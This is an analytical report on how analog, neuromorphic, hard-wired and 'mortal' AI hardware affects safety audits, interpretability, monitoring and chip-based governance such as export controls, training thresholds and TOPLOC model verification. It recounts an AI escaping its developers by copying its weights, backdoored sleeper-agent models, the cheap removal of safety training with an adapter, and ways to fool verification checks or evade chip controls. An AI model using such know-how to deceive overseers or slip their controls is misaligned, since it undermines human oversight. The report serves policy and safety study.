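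Retraining also requires the activations, because backpropagation uses them to calculate how each weight should change. The developer then writes the new weights. If the correction damages something else, the developer can restore the old weights from disk.

### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton described computation that lacks these options, which he called mortal because the knowledge dies with the device. His paper on the forward-forward algorithm, a form of local learning, considered a device that learns to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, such as unknown variations in its wiring. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes his conclusion that the weights are then "only useful for that specific hardware instance". Hinton wanted such computation because it could save energy. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes his suggestion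 that it may be the only way to run a trillion-weight network on a few watts.

A mortal device can pass on what it knows only by teaching. Another device has to imitate its outputs, which Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls "a slow and painful process". A rough calculation shows how slow. Copying 100 billion 8-bit weights means moving 800 billion bits, which takes 8 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a student that sees only the teacher's text would need at least 47 billion tokens to receive as much information. At 1,000 tokens a second, that takes a year and a half. (A student doesn't need every bit, and it learns faster if it also sees the probabilities the teacher gave to the other tokens.)

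Digital copies don't have this problem. Thousands of them can study different data and then average their weight changes, so each gains from what the others learned. Hinton concluded that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and that people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence that sought control. Easy copying helps safety researchers, but Hinton thinks it is also a large part of what makes digital AI dangerous.

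Other researchers have widened the idea. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, describe a machine that works to keep itself in existence, as an organism does, and argue that artificial general intelligence may require one. They accept that people could no longer move programs between machines, but expect large energy savings in return. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) applies the term to lumps of laboratory-grown brain tissue, whose hardware and software are inseparable.

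Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton, in which a mortal computation is either an ordinary computation whose details outsiders don't know or one that goes beyond what a Turing machine does. The difference matters for inspection because, on the first reading, someone who measured the device thoroughly enough could copy it, so its mortality would depend on how hard it is to measure. Kleiner also argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one, since some animals are probably conscious and nobody can program them. The Taalas HC1 chip shows a weakness in this argument, because nobody can program it to run anything but its one model, yet the same model also runs as ordinary software.

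Analog chips are only partly mortal. Ulmann and colleagues write that engineers can't copy weights from one analog chip to another without at least fine-tuning the network on the chip that will run it. That may be too strict, because Karfakis and Gupta kept most of a model's ability without retraining in the simulations described earlier, and IBM trained models to tolerate the errors of such chips in general. In both cases the original weights remain a digital file, and each chip holds an imperfect copy. A system becomes fully mortal only when it learns on the device and comes to depend on that device's quirks.

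### Hard to steal, hard to back up

A thief who stole a mortal device would have only one copy of the model, not the thousand they could run from a stolen file of weights. An AI on such a device couldn't escape its developers by sending its weights over the internet, and they could shut it down for good by destroying the device. *Cognitive Silicon* (2025), a speculative design for future computers, suggests that limits of this kind may be needed to give machines human-like values. It includes no experiments, and people don't reliably have good aims even though their knowledge dies with them.

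The protection against theft isn't complete either. Anyone who can ask the device enough questions can train a digital model on its answers. If the developer used a digital model of the device during training, a thief could steal that one too.

This protection against copying also makes the device harder to correct and inspect. If a week of further training makes the device dangerous, the owner has no earlier version to restore. An auditor can't take a copy away and attack it. On a GPU, an auditor can start a thousand attempts to provoke bad behaviour from exactly the same state, but a device that learns in use may change after the first attempt, so later attempts may be testing a different system.

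Most unusual hardware has some of these problems and not others:

| Hardware | Can people copy the weights? | Can they read internal signals? | Can they correct the weights later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU or TPU | Exactly | Yes, cheaply | Yes |
| Hard-wired digital | Exactly, from the original file | Yes, by running that file on a GPU | No, apart from a small add-on |
| Digital neuromorphic | Exactly | Yes, but moving the data off the chip takes time | Yes |
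| Analog in-memory | Approximately | Only through converters | Yes, but imprecisely, and rewriting wears out some cells |
| Quantum | Usually, as settings on an ordinary computer | No, because measuring changes the state | Yes |
| Nanowire network | No | Only at the electrodes | No established method |
| Living neurons | No | For a small share of the cells | Only by further stimulation |

### Reading the signals inside

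An activation on an analog chip is a voltage or a current, which must pass through a converter before anyone can record it. Most current designs convert the output of every crossbar, so the numbers are available. But Ulmann and colleagues point out that conversion can take more energy and space than the analog calculation itself, and that an ideal accelerator would therefore keep everything analog until the final output. Interpretability researchers would then lose the numbers they record. Designers could keep a few converters and sample some layers occasionally, which might be enough for research but not for a monitor that has to check every request.

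Wright and colleagues go further still. In one of their designs, a model's weights are tiny variations in a block of glass, and the computation happens as light passes through it. Detectors measure only the light that comes out. Nobody has built such a device at the scale they imagine, up to 10¹⁸ weights. Size alone would make such a model hard to inspect. By their estimate, reading 10¹⁸ weights of one byte each from a memory at a terabit a second would take 90 days.

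Digital neuromorphic chips pose a milder problem. Their spikes are packets of data that a computer can log, but many standard tools don't work on the spiking networks these chips run. Attribution methods, which identify the parts of an input that led to an output, often rely on gradients, and a spike has no usable gradient. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reported that only a handful of attribution methods existed for spiking networks.

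There are now more methods for explaining the outputs of spiking neural networks. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) translates a small network that reads handwritten digits into logical formulas, then uses a solver to find sets of pixels that explain each answer. Unlike SHAP, a popular attribution method, this method guarantees that an explanation contains no completely irrelevant pixels. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (2026) describes a gradient-free attribution method for spiking transformers and tests it on compact image classifiers.

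*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) studies groups of neurons in a simulated spiking image classifier with 11.2 million weights. The researchers showed the classifier 10,000 pictures and, for each neuron, found the neurons in the previous layer that tended to fire at the same time. The more of this group fired together, the more likely the neuron was to fire. The neuron's activity reliably indicated what was in the picture only when much of the group fired at once, which was rare. Adding noise to the pictures disrupted the pattern, so monitoring it might help detect tampering. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the groups cause the network's answers, which would require interfering with the groups.

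Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, they argue that reconstructing what a neuromorphic system attended to would mean correlating the spikes of millions of neurons at microsecond precision, and that no person could follow the results. But nobody can follow the raw activations of a language model on a GPU either, which is why researchers build tools such as autoencoders. The studies above suggest that they can build tools for spikes too. It's unclear how far such tools will scale, though, because the classifier in *Rare Events, Real Signals* is about a nine-thousandth of the size of a 100-billion-weight model.

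### Testing one device out of many

If devices differ, a test of one gives less information about the next. Wright and colleagues expect every physical foundation model to be slightly different because of manufacturing variations and later damage, such as from temperature changes or cosmic rays. Small digital networks before and after the main device could correct the differences, but each device may need its own correction, and so its own test.

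Suppose one device in 50 has a flaw that makes it unsafe. Someone who tests ten devices has an 82% chance of missing the flaw altogether. To have a 95% chance of including at least one flawed device, they need to test 149:

$$1 - 0.98^{149} \approx 0.95$$

Testing 149 devices at 3,000 requests each takes 447,000 requests, and it still doesn't reveal which of the untested devices are flawed. Manufacturers could test every unit before sale, as they do with many other products. Wright and colleagues compare this to regular inspections of cars, but note that nobody yet knows which faults to look for.

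### Drift after the test

Some hardware can change after the AI running on it has been tested for safety. Living neurons change constantly. Analog memory fades even when unused, and Ulmann and colleagues note that it may need periodic recalibration or retraining, which produces a slightly different system each time. Some neuromorphic chips can also adjust their own weights while running.

Kashif and colleagues argue that none of the usual forms of audit work on a system whose weights keep changing in response to its surroundings. Auditors can study a system's answers, inspect its weights and activations, or check the records of its data and development. In a system that keeps learning this way, the answers may not recur, the weights are out of date as soon as someone reads them, and the records never cover all the data.

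This is a good argument about chips that learn in use, but Kashif and colleagues apply it to neuromorphic systems in general, many of which run with fixed weights. One of their own examples is a version of an existing language model running on IBM's NorthPole, and auditors could study that model as a file. Models on ordinary chips can also change in use. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that update their own weights. On digital hardware, though, a developer can log every update and undo them all by reloading the original file.

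To monitor drift without reading out the weights, Kashif and colleagues propose counting how many of them change. Many neuromorphic chips can send a simple signal each time learning alters a weight, which lets the operator calculate a weight-change ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{weights changed in a given period}}{\text{total number of weights}}$$

If a chip with a billion weights normally changes 2 million of them an hour, *R* is 0.2%. A jump to 20% would suggest that the chip is learning something new or that someone has tampered with it, and the operator could restrict it until somebody investigates.

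The ratio would be easy to publish, but it counts changes without measuring their effects, and small changes can have large effects. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on one GPU for under $200. They used a low-rank adapter, an add-on with far fewer weights than the model. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that a system is still safe.

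### Weights nobody can change

Hard-wired chips have the opposite problem. Their weights are part of the circuit, so nobody can corrupt them, which Wright and colleagues count as a security advantage, but nobody can repair them either. If someone discovers after the sale that a model gives dangerous advice, the manufacturer can't update it. Wright and colleagues also expect training on human feedback and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model), two common forms of correction, to be difficult on their physical models.

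*AI baked into silicon*, a newsletter article, compares such chips to open-weight models, which anyone can download. In both cases the developer can't withdraw the model or watch how people use it. Owners of open-weight models can also train away the safeguards, which a hard-wired chip should prevent. However, Taalas says its chip supports low-rank adapters, the same kind of add-on that Lermen and colleagues used, and the article warns that someone could alter the memory that holds them. Locking that memory would protect the safeguards, but it would also stop the manufacturer from using adapters to fix mistakes.

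So far this affects only a small model, but *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a way to hard-wire much larger ones. *Exstill* (2026) describes a compromise in which the chip fixes the network's design but loads its weights from a file. Developers could then correct the model by retraining it, as long as the design stayed the same.

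### Faster than anyone can read

The HC1 writes almost 17,000 tokens a second. In a 2019 review of reading studies, Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. If a word is two tokens, as in the comparison with the brain, that is

$$\frac{238 \times 2}{60} \approx 8\ \text{tokens per second}$$

A person would need over 2,100 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to read the text the chip generates in one hour.

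But human review was already too slow to keep up with GPUs. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), Taalas says its chip is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, which implies that the H200 generates about 233 tokens a second. That is 29 times as fast as a person reads, for a single user, and a data centre has thousands of GPUs. People who oversee AI at this scale have to read samples or use other models as monitors, and those monitors can run on fast chips too.

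Speed makes more difference when a person has to approve an action before an AI agent carries it out. Suppose approval takes one minute. If the agent needs two minutes to prepare each action, approval makes the work take 1.5 times as long. If a faster chip cuts the preparation to five seconds, the work takes 13 times as long with approval as without it, and companies would have a much stronger reason to drop the safeguard.

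### Rager and Webster on nanowire networks

In *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager and Webster (2023) assessed nanowire networks, which combine several of these problems. To make one, researchers put a drop of liquid full of tiny wires on an insulating surface. The wires settle at random, so every network has a different layout that nobody designed. Electrical signals pass through the junctions where wires touch, and they can change how well a junction conducts, break a wire or reconnect it.

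People already use these networks for simple tasks through reservoir computing. The random network transforms an input in a complicated way, and an ordinary layer is trained to interpret the output at the electrodes. This has worked in small tests of image and speech recognition. Rager and Webster knew of no method that trained a network purely by changing its own wires and junctions. They expected developers to use physics-aware training and then run the trained network without the digital computer.

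Nanowire networks are attractive because they are cheap to make and use little energy. One estimate is that they use about a hundredth of the energy of an A100 GPU per operation. That estimate is shaky, because it relies on measurements of single pulses and on a conversion between two different kinds of operation.

Rager and Webster were concerned about interpretability, because it's hard to explain what an AI does if it contains a network whose structure nobody knows. In a forum version of the report, they added that they knew of no active research on interpreting AI at the level of hardware. They were also concerned that an artificial general intelligence might seek power as a means to some other goal. They thought this less likely with the networks of the time, which mainly had short-term memory.

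Rager and Webster would worry more if the networks gained long-term memory, if people could reliably control how the wires and junctions change, or if cheap kits let hobbyists make the hardware. Other developments might make the networks safer. The digital computer used in training could serve as a reference for studying the network. The networks also seem to process information best at a critical point, where signals neither die out nor set off avalanches, so understanding this state better might help people monitor what a network can do. Rager and Webster cautioned that the link between criticality and intelligence is unclear.

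Overall, Rager and Webster judged that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowire devices than from conventional hardware, though they gave no numerical probability. In a summary page also titled *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager attributes this to the heavy investment in standard chips and the unsolved problems of making nanowire devices. Rager expects neuromorphic devices to be the first choice for specialised low-power uses instead. The judgement has held up so far, since the leading AI systems of late 2026 all run on conventional accelerators.

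They also answered four objections to their own concern. Three were that nanowires may develop too slowly to matter, that nobody has shown the networks can usefully reorganise themselves, and that manufacture may stay difficult. To the first two, they mostly replied that progress is uncertain and that somebody should make a proper forecast. To the third, they replied that molecular biology techniques have spread from a few laboratories to hobbyists.

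The remaining objection is that researchers could simulate the hardware on ordinary computers, so existing safety work would carry over. Rager and Webster replied that simulating large physical systems is often infeasible, and that even a perfect simulation would need new interpretability methods. They are right about large networks. But an accurate simulation of a small one would let researchers do everything they can do with a file, and they could develop the new methods on it, as *Rare Events, Real Signals* did for spikes.

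Rager and Webster recommended paying people who already build this hardware to work on its safety. They had found only one paragraph about misaligned AI in a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing. The proposal is sensible because it would cost little and wouldn't take many safety researchers away from language models, where the more urgent risks are.

### Would the chip change a model's goals?

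Many safety researchers worry most about a model that pursues the wrong goals or deceives the people who test it. Those faults come from training data and objectives, so a new chip would not remove them. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, even though the models ran on ordinary digital hardware, where the researchers could read and change every weight. The same weights should produce the same behaviour on a neuromorphic chip, at least if the conversion worked well.

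This is a strong reason to spend most safety effort on training, whatever the hardware, but access to the hardware still matters. In a follow-up experiment a few months later, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues applied a simple test to such models' activations and could tell almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. They warned that bad behaviour that arises naturally may be harder to detect than behaviour that researchers put there on purpose. The test needed activations, so nobody could have run it on a device that reveals only its final output. Hardware that learns in use could also affect goals more directly, because training never stops and the developer no longer chooses all the data.

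Engineers have measured how analog cells vary and drift, and how fast the new chips write. Claims about how these properties would affect audits and corrections are mostly inferences from those measurements. Researchers could test the claims directly by hiding a fault in a small network and running it on both a GPU and an analog or neuromorphic chip. They could then see whether auditors who don't know what the fault is can find and remove it equally well on each. None of the studies described here has tried this.

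## Would new hardware weaken rules that work through chips?

New hardware would weaken several of the rules that work through chips, because most of them define a powerful chip or model by how much digital arithmetic it does. Governments can rewrite a definition within a year or so, but regaining control of chip manufacturing would be much harder. They are more likely to lose that control to new makers of ordinary accelerators than to makers of analog or photonic chips.

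### Why governments regulate chips

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on the chips it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case for it. Chips are easy to detect because a large training run takes thousands of them and a lot of power and cooling. Governments can also withhold chips, while algorithms and model weights are harder to control because anyone with a copy can pass them on. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed.

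Finally, very few companies can make the best chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Rules for AI chips would also not affect most of the chip industry. Sastry and colleagues estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres.

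More efficient hardware would make a large project harder to detect. Repeating GPT-6 Astra's training run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% of peak speed would take about 275,000 H100s, drawing 190 megawatts. Hardware that used a hundredth of the energy would draw 1.9 megawatts, no more than many industrial sites. Nobody has such hardware for training, though, and a developer who got it would probably train a larger model. Sastry and colleagues argue that although a given level of ability takes less compute every year, the leading models take more, so their developers remain visible.

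### What export controls count

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. It rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), the government's online text of the rules, defines as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

where *M* is the number of multiplications with addition that the chip can do each second, in trillions, and *b* the number of bits in the numbers it multiplies. The H100's 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second already include the factor of 2, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. The strictest controls start at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

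In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of these controls, extended them to remote use. Until then, Chinese companies could still use restricted chips over the internet (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

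It is unclear how these rules apply to analog chips. The rules cover chips with "one or more digital processing units", and an analog crossbar is not a digital processing unit. However, their list of examples includes "in-memory processors". Most analog chips also have some digital circuits, but those do only a small part of the arithmetic.

Even if officials decided to count the analog part, they would have to choose a value for *b*, because a current has no number of bits. If an analog chip did as many multiplications a second as an H100, treating its currents as 4-bit numbers would give it a TPP of 3,960, which is below the main limit. Treating them as 6-bit numbers would give it a TPP of 5,940, which is above the limit. A chip below the main limit might also escape the lower limits, which depend on performance per area. The rules count only the area of chips with the raised transistors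 of newer processes, so an analog chip from an older factory could have a counted area of zero.

TPP can also overstate what a chip can do. In 2023 a team at Tsinghua University described ACCEL, a chip that classifies images with light and analog electronics, and reported that it performs 4,600 trillion operations a second. Even at 4 bits, that would give it a TPP of 18,400, higher than an H100's, but ACCEL can't run a language model.

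The list has separate entries for "optical computers" and "neural computers" of any speed, but the definitions are narrow. For example, a neural computer must be able to change the strength and number of its connections in response to earlier data, so a chip with fixed weights might not qualify. Quantum computers with 34 or more qubits need a licence if their error rates are low enough, except for quantum annealers such as D-Wave's.

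BIS has replaced its performance measures before. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it dropped one that no longer separated cheap off-the-shelf computers from special high-performance machines. It replaced its first measure for AI chips with TPP after only a year. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS agreed with a commenter that the first measure was ambiguous, because the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation" even for digital chips. BIS could adopt a new measure for analog chips too, such as how fast they run a standard model, though that measure wouldn't work for a chip with a different model wired into it.

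### Thresholds for training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and it puts extra duties on the developers of such models. A floating-point number, such as 1.5 × 2³, is written in a computer's version of scientific notation.

It is hard to apply this threshold to a spiking network. Take a layer with a million connections that needs eight time steps to pass on its values, and suppose that 10% of its neurons fire in each step. There are at least four ways to count its work:

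| What to count | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| The ordinary layer that the spiking layer imitates | 2 million |
| Every connection in every time step | 16 million |
| The additions that the chip carries out | 0.8 million |
| Floating-point operations, if the chip adds whole numbers | 0 |

The second count is 20 times the third, so a training run that came to 2 × 10²⁵ operations by the second method, twice the EU's threshold, would come to only 10²⁴ by the third. An analog crossbar raises the same problem because it gets its sums from currents rather than countable operations.

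Careful wording solves part of this problem. California's 2025 law on frontier models counts "integer or floating-point operations", which would include a spiking chip's additions. The EU's threshold is only a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it based on the model's capabilities.

The threshold also still works for models that developers train on GPUs and then convert, because the original training counts. All the larger spiking and analog language models described earlier began that way. The threshold is harder to apply to a chip that keeps learning in use, because its training never ends and there is no clear point at which to total the compute.

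### Can older factories make the new chips?

Older factories can make some of these chips. Photonic chips are the clearest case, because light needs channels hundreds of nanometres wide, which old machines can print. The electronic part of ACCEL was made with a 180-nanometre process, which dates from around 2000. Among neuromorphic chips, SpiNNaker 2 uses a 22-nanometre process, but Intel made Loihi 2 with extreme ultraviolet machines. Neuromorphic chips need a lot of memory beside their processing units, and an older process fits less of it on each chip.

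A photonic processor like Lightmatter's could fall under US chip rules because of its ordinary electronics, which include about 50 billion transistors. Under these rules, a factory that makes chips at the 14/16-nanometre generation or below must assume that a chip is restricted unless the factory can show otherwise, for instance because an approved designer vouches for the chip or because the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrowed the ways to show that a chip is exempt.

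Chips that keep all their weights beside their processing units would also avoid US export controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits next to a GPU, because these chips don't need any.

All this makes unusual chips attractive to China, whose researchers are active in every family. In August 2025 Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, a neuromorphic computer with 960 chips and over 2 billion artificial neurons. The same year, a pilot line in Wuxi began producing photonic chips on 6-inch wafers. China probably spends much less on such hardware than on ordinary chips, though public figures are incomplete. The third round of its national chip fund, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the whole semiconductor industry.

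### Functions built into chips

Some proposals would have the chip help enforce the rules. In 2025 members of the US Congress proposed requiring exported AI chips to confirm their location, and that December Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software for this. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen couldn't pass this test with a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away.

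This would work for almost any hardware, because the circuit that signs the number doesn't have to do the AI's calculations. The main difficulty would be attaching the signing circuit so firmly that nobody could leave it in Singapore and ship the rest of the hardware to Shenzhen.

Sastry and colleagues discuss several other functions. A chip could stop working unless a regulator renews its licence, or start a very large training run only if several parties enter their keys. It could also have fast connections to a few neighbours but slow ones to all other chips, so that buyers couldn't combine thousands of them for training. This last limit would restrict wafer-sized processors less, since each already does the work of many GPUs.

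Monitoring what a chip trains depends more on the type of hardware. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they hold, so that inspectors could later check the copies against the developer's account of the training. Digital neuromorphic chips could do this, but an analog chip could save only an approximate copy, so inspectors would have to decide how large a mismatch counts as evidence of cheating.

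### Checking which model gave an answer

Regulators, customers or treaty partners may also want to know whether a data centre is running the model it claims to run. If they have the model's weights, they can run it on the same text and compare the results. They can't demand an exact match, because different chips round differently. A cryptographic proof would avoid this problem but is far too slow. With one method, proving that a model with 13 billion weights produced 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days.

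Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, developed a fast check that tolerates rounding:

1. As the model writes, the provider looks at the numbers in its last layer. After every 32 tokens it picks out the 128 largest, which rounding affects least.
2. It stores their positions and values compactly, as the coefficients of a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space that the last layer's numbers for all 32 tokens would need.
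3. The checker runs the finished text through the same model in one pass, like a prompt, which is much faster than generating it.
4. The checker compares the two sets of numbers. In floating-point form, a number such as 1.5 × 2³ has an exponent (3) and a mantissa (1.5). The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

The next table shows how many exponents differed in their tests, which used models with 8 to 70 billion weights.

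| Difference between provider and checker | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
| --- | --- |
| Type or number of GPUs | at most 20 |
| Software for the attention calculation | at most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the topic of poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| Another model | at least 125 |

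The check made no mistakes on these tests. Ong and colleagues chose the limit of 38 after seeing such results, which makes a perfect score less impressive, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. The tests covered only two GPU models, Nvidia's A100 and RTX 4090. Small changes, such as light retraining or a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, are much harder to detect.

A provider can also cheat by writing the text with a cheap model and then running the expensive one over it once to get the right numbers. An operator could use the same trick to pass off a forbidden model's text as the work of an approved one. To catch this, the checker would also have to test whether the approved model was likely to choose those tokens.

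Analog hardware would need much looser limits. TOPLOC allows the mantissas to differ by 10 steps on average. Just above 1, a step in the 16-bit format is 1/128, so an analog chip whose final numbers were typically off by 10% would differ by about 13 steps and fail the check even though it ran the right model. Looser limits would let it pass but would also let more altered models through. If the weights exist only inside one device, this kind of check is impossible because nobody else can run the model.

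### Rules for neuromorphic systems

Kashif and colleagues argue that three kinds of rule don't fit neuromorphic chips. Compute thresholds miss these chips because the chips do little conventional arithmetic. Rules that require developers to document a model's inner workings are written for models whose weights stay fixed. Rules on data, such as the AI Act's requirement to document the training data of high-risk systems, are written for systems that finish training before they are used, but a neuromorphic chip in a car or a medical device might keep learning from whatever it senses.

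The last two points hold only for chips that learn in use. Kashif and colleagues support the first with IBM's NorthPole, which ran a language model with 3 billion weights at about 73 times the energy efficiency of an H100. But NorthPole was serving 28 requests at a time, while the H100 was serving one. If the H100 had also handled 28 requests in the same time and at the same power, NorthPole's advantage would have been only about 2.6 times. NorthPole does the same multiplications as a GPU, with less precise numbers, so regulators can count them. Two of the paper's American examples are out of date. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and the November rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the end of the Biden administration.

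Besides the weight-change ratio, Kashif and colleagues propose that makers of chips for small devices publish the energy each answer takes on a standard test. Loihi 2 needs about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while a GPU needs 10 to 30. Publishing these figures would help buyers but do little to show whether a system is dangerous, because a chip that uses very little energy can run either a harmless or a harmful model. They also propose classifying systems by whether the weights are fixed, keep changing or exist as analog quantities, which is more useful because auditors could then see which methods can work. Their other suggestions are to build protected logs and energy limits into the hardware and to coordinate the rules between countries.

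### New factories as points of control

At first, a new kind of chip would probably have even fewer makers than GPUs do. Kashif and colleagues describe small production runs, high design costs and few suppliers for neuromorphic chips. Sastry and colleagues expect such chips to depend on the existing silicon supply chain in the short term, and point out that better hardware wouldn't remove the need for large amounts of computing power. A developer training a leading model on photonic chips would still need a huge number of them, made in factories that cost billions of dollars to build.

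Governments could regulate those factories, but they might not be the governments that control GPUs today. The analog flash design described earlier needs many layers of memory cells rather than the finest circuits, so ASML's best machines would matter less. The most important companies would be the few that make advanced flash memory. One of them, Yangtze Memory Technologies, is in Wuhan, China, so the United States and its allies would have less control over flash-based AI chips than they have over GPUs.

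### More makers of ordinary chips

The same shift is already happening with digital accelerators. Google, Amazon and AMD compete with Nvidia, but that hardly weakens export controls, because TSMC makes most of their chips and the rules apply to any designer. Huawei's Ascend chips are a bigger problem because Chinese factories can make them without extreme ultraviolet machines, though less efficiently, and some leading Chinese models already run on them. Sastry and colleagues warned that export controls would strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain without US involvement, and BIS acknowledged in 2023 that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap.

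Ascend chips cause none of the measurement problems described above. They multiply digital numbers, so officials can calculate their TPP and apply the EU's training threshold as usual. Someone would have to test checks such as TOPLOC on Ascend chips, but the chips were about as noisy as Nvidia's in the experiment described earlier. The United States does lose the ability to withhold the chips, since it can't stop a Chinese company from selling to Chinese customers. Location checks have the same limit, because they work only if the manufacturer builds them in.

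Unusual hardware would take years to spread, which gives regulators time to write definitions that cover it. They have much less time to deal with Huawei's Ascend chips, which are already on sale. If China can make enough good accelerators of its own, rules that rely on withholding chips will need China's cooperation, whatever the chips are made of.
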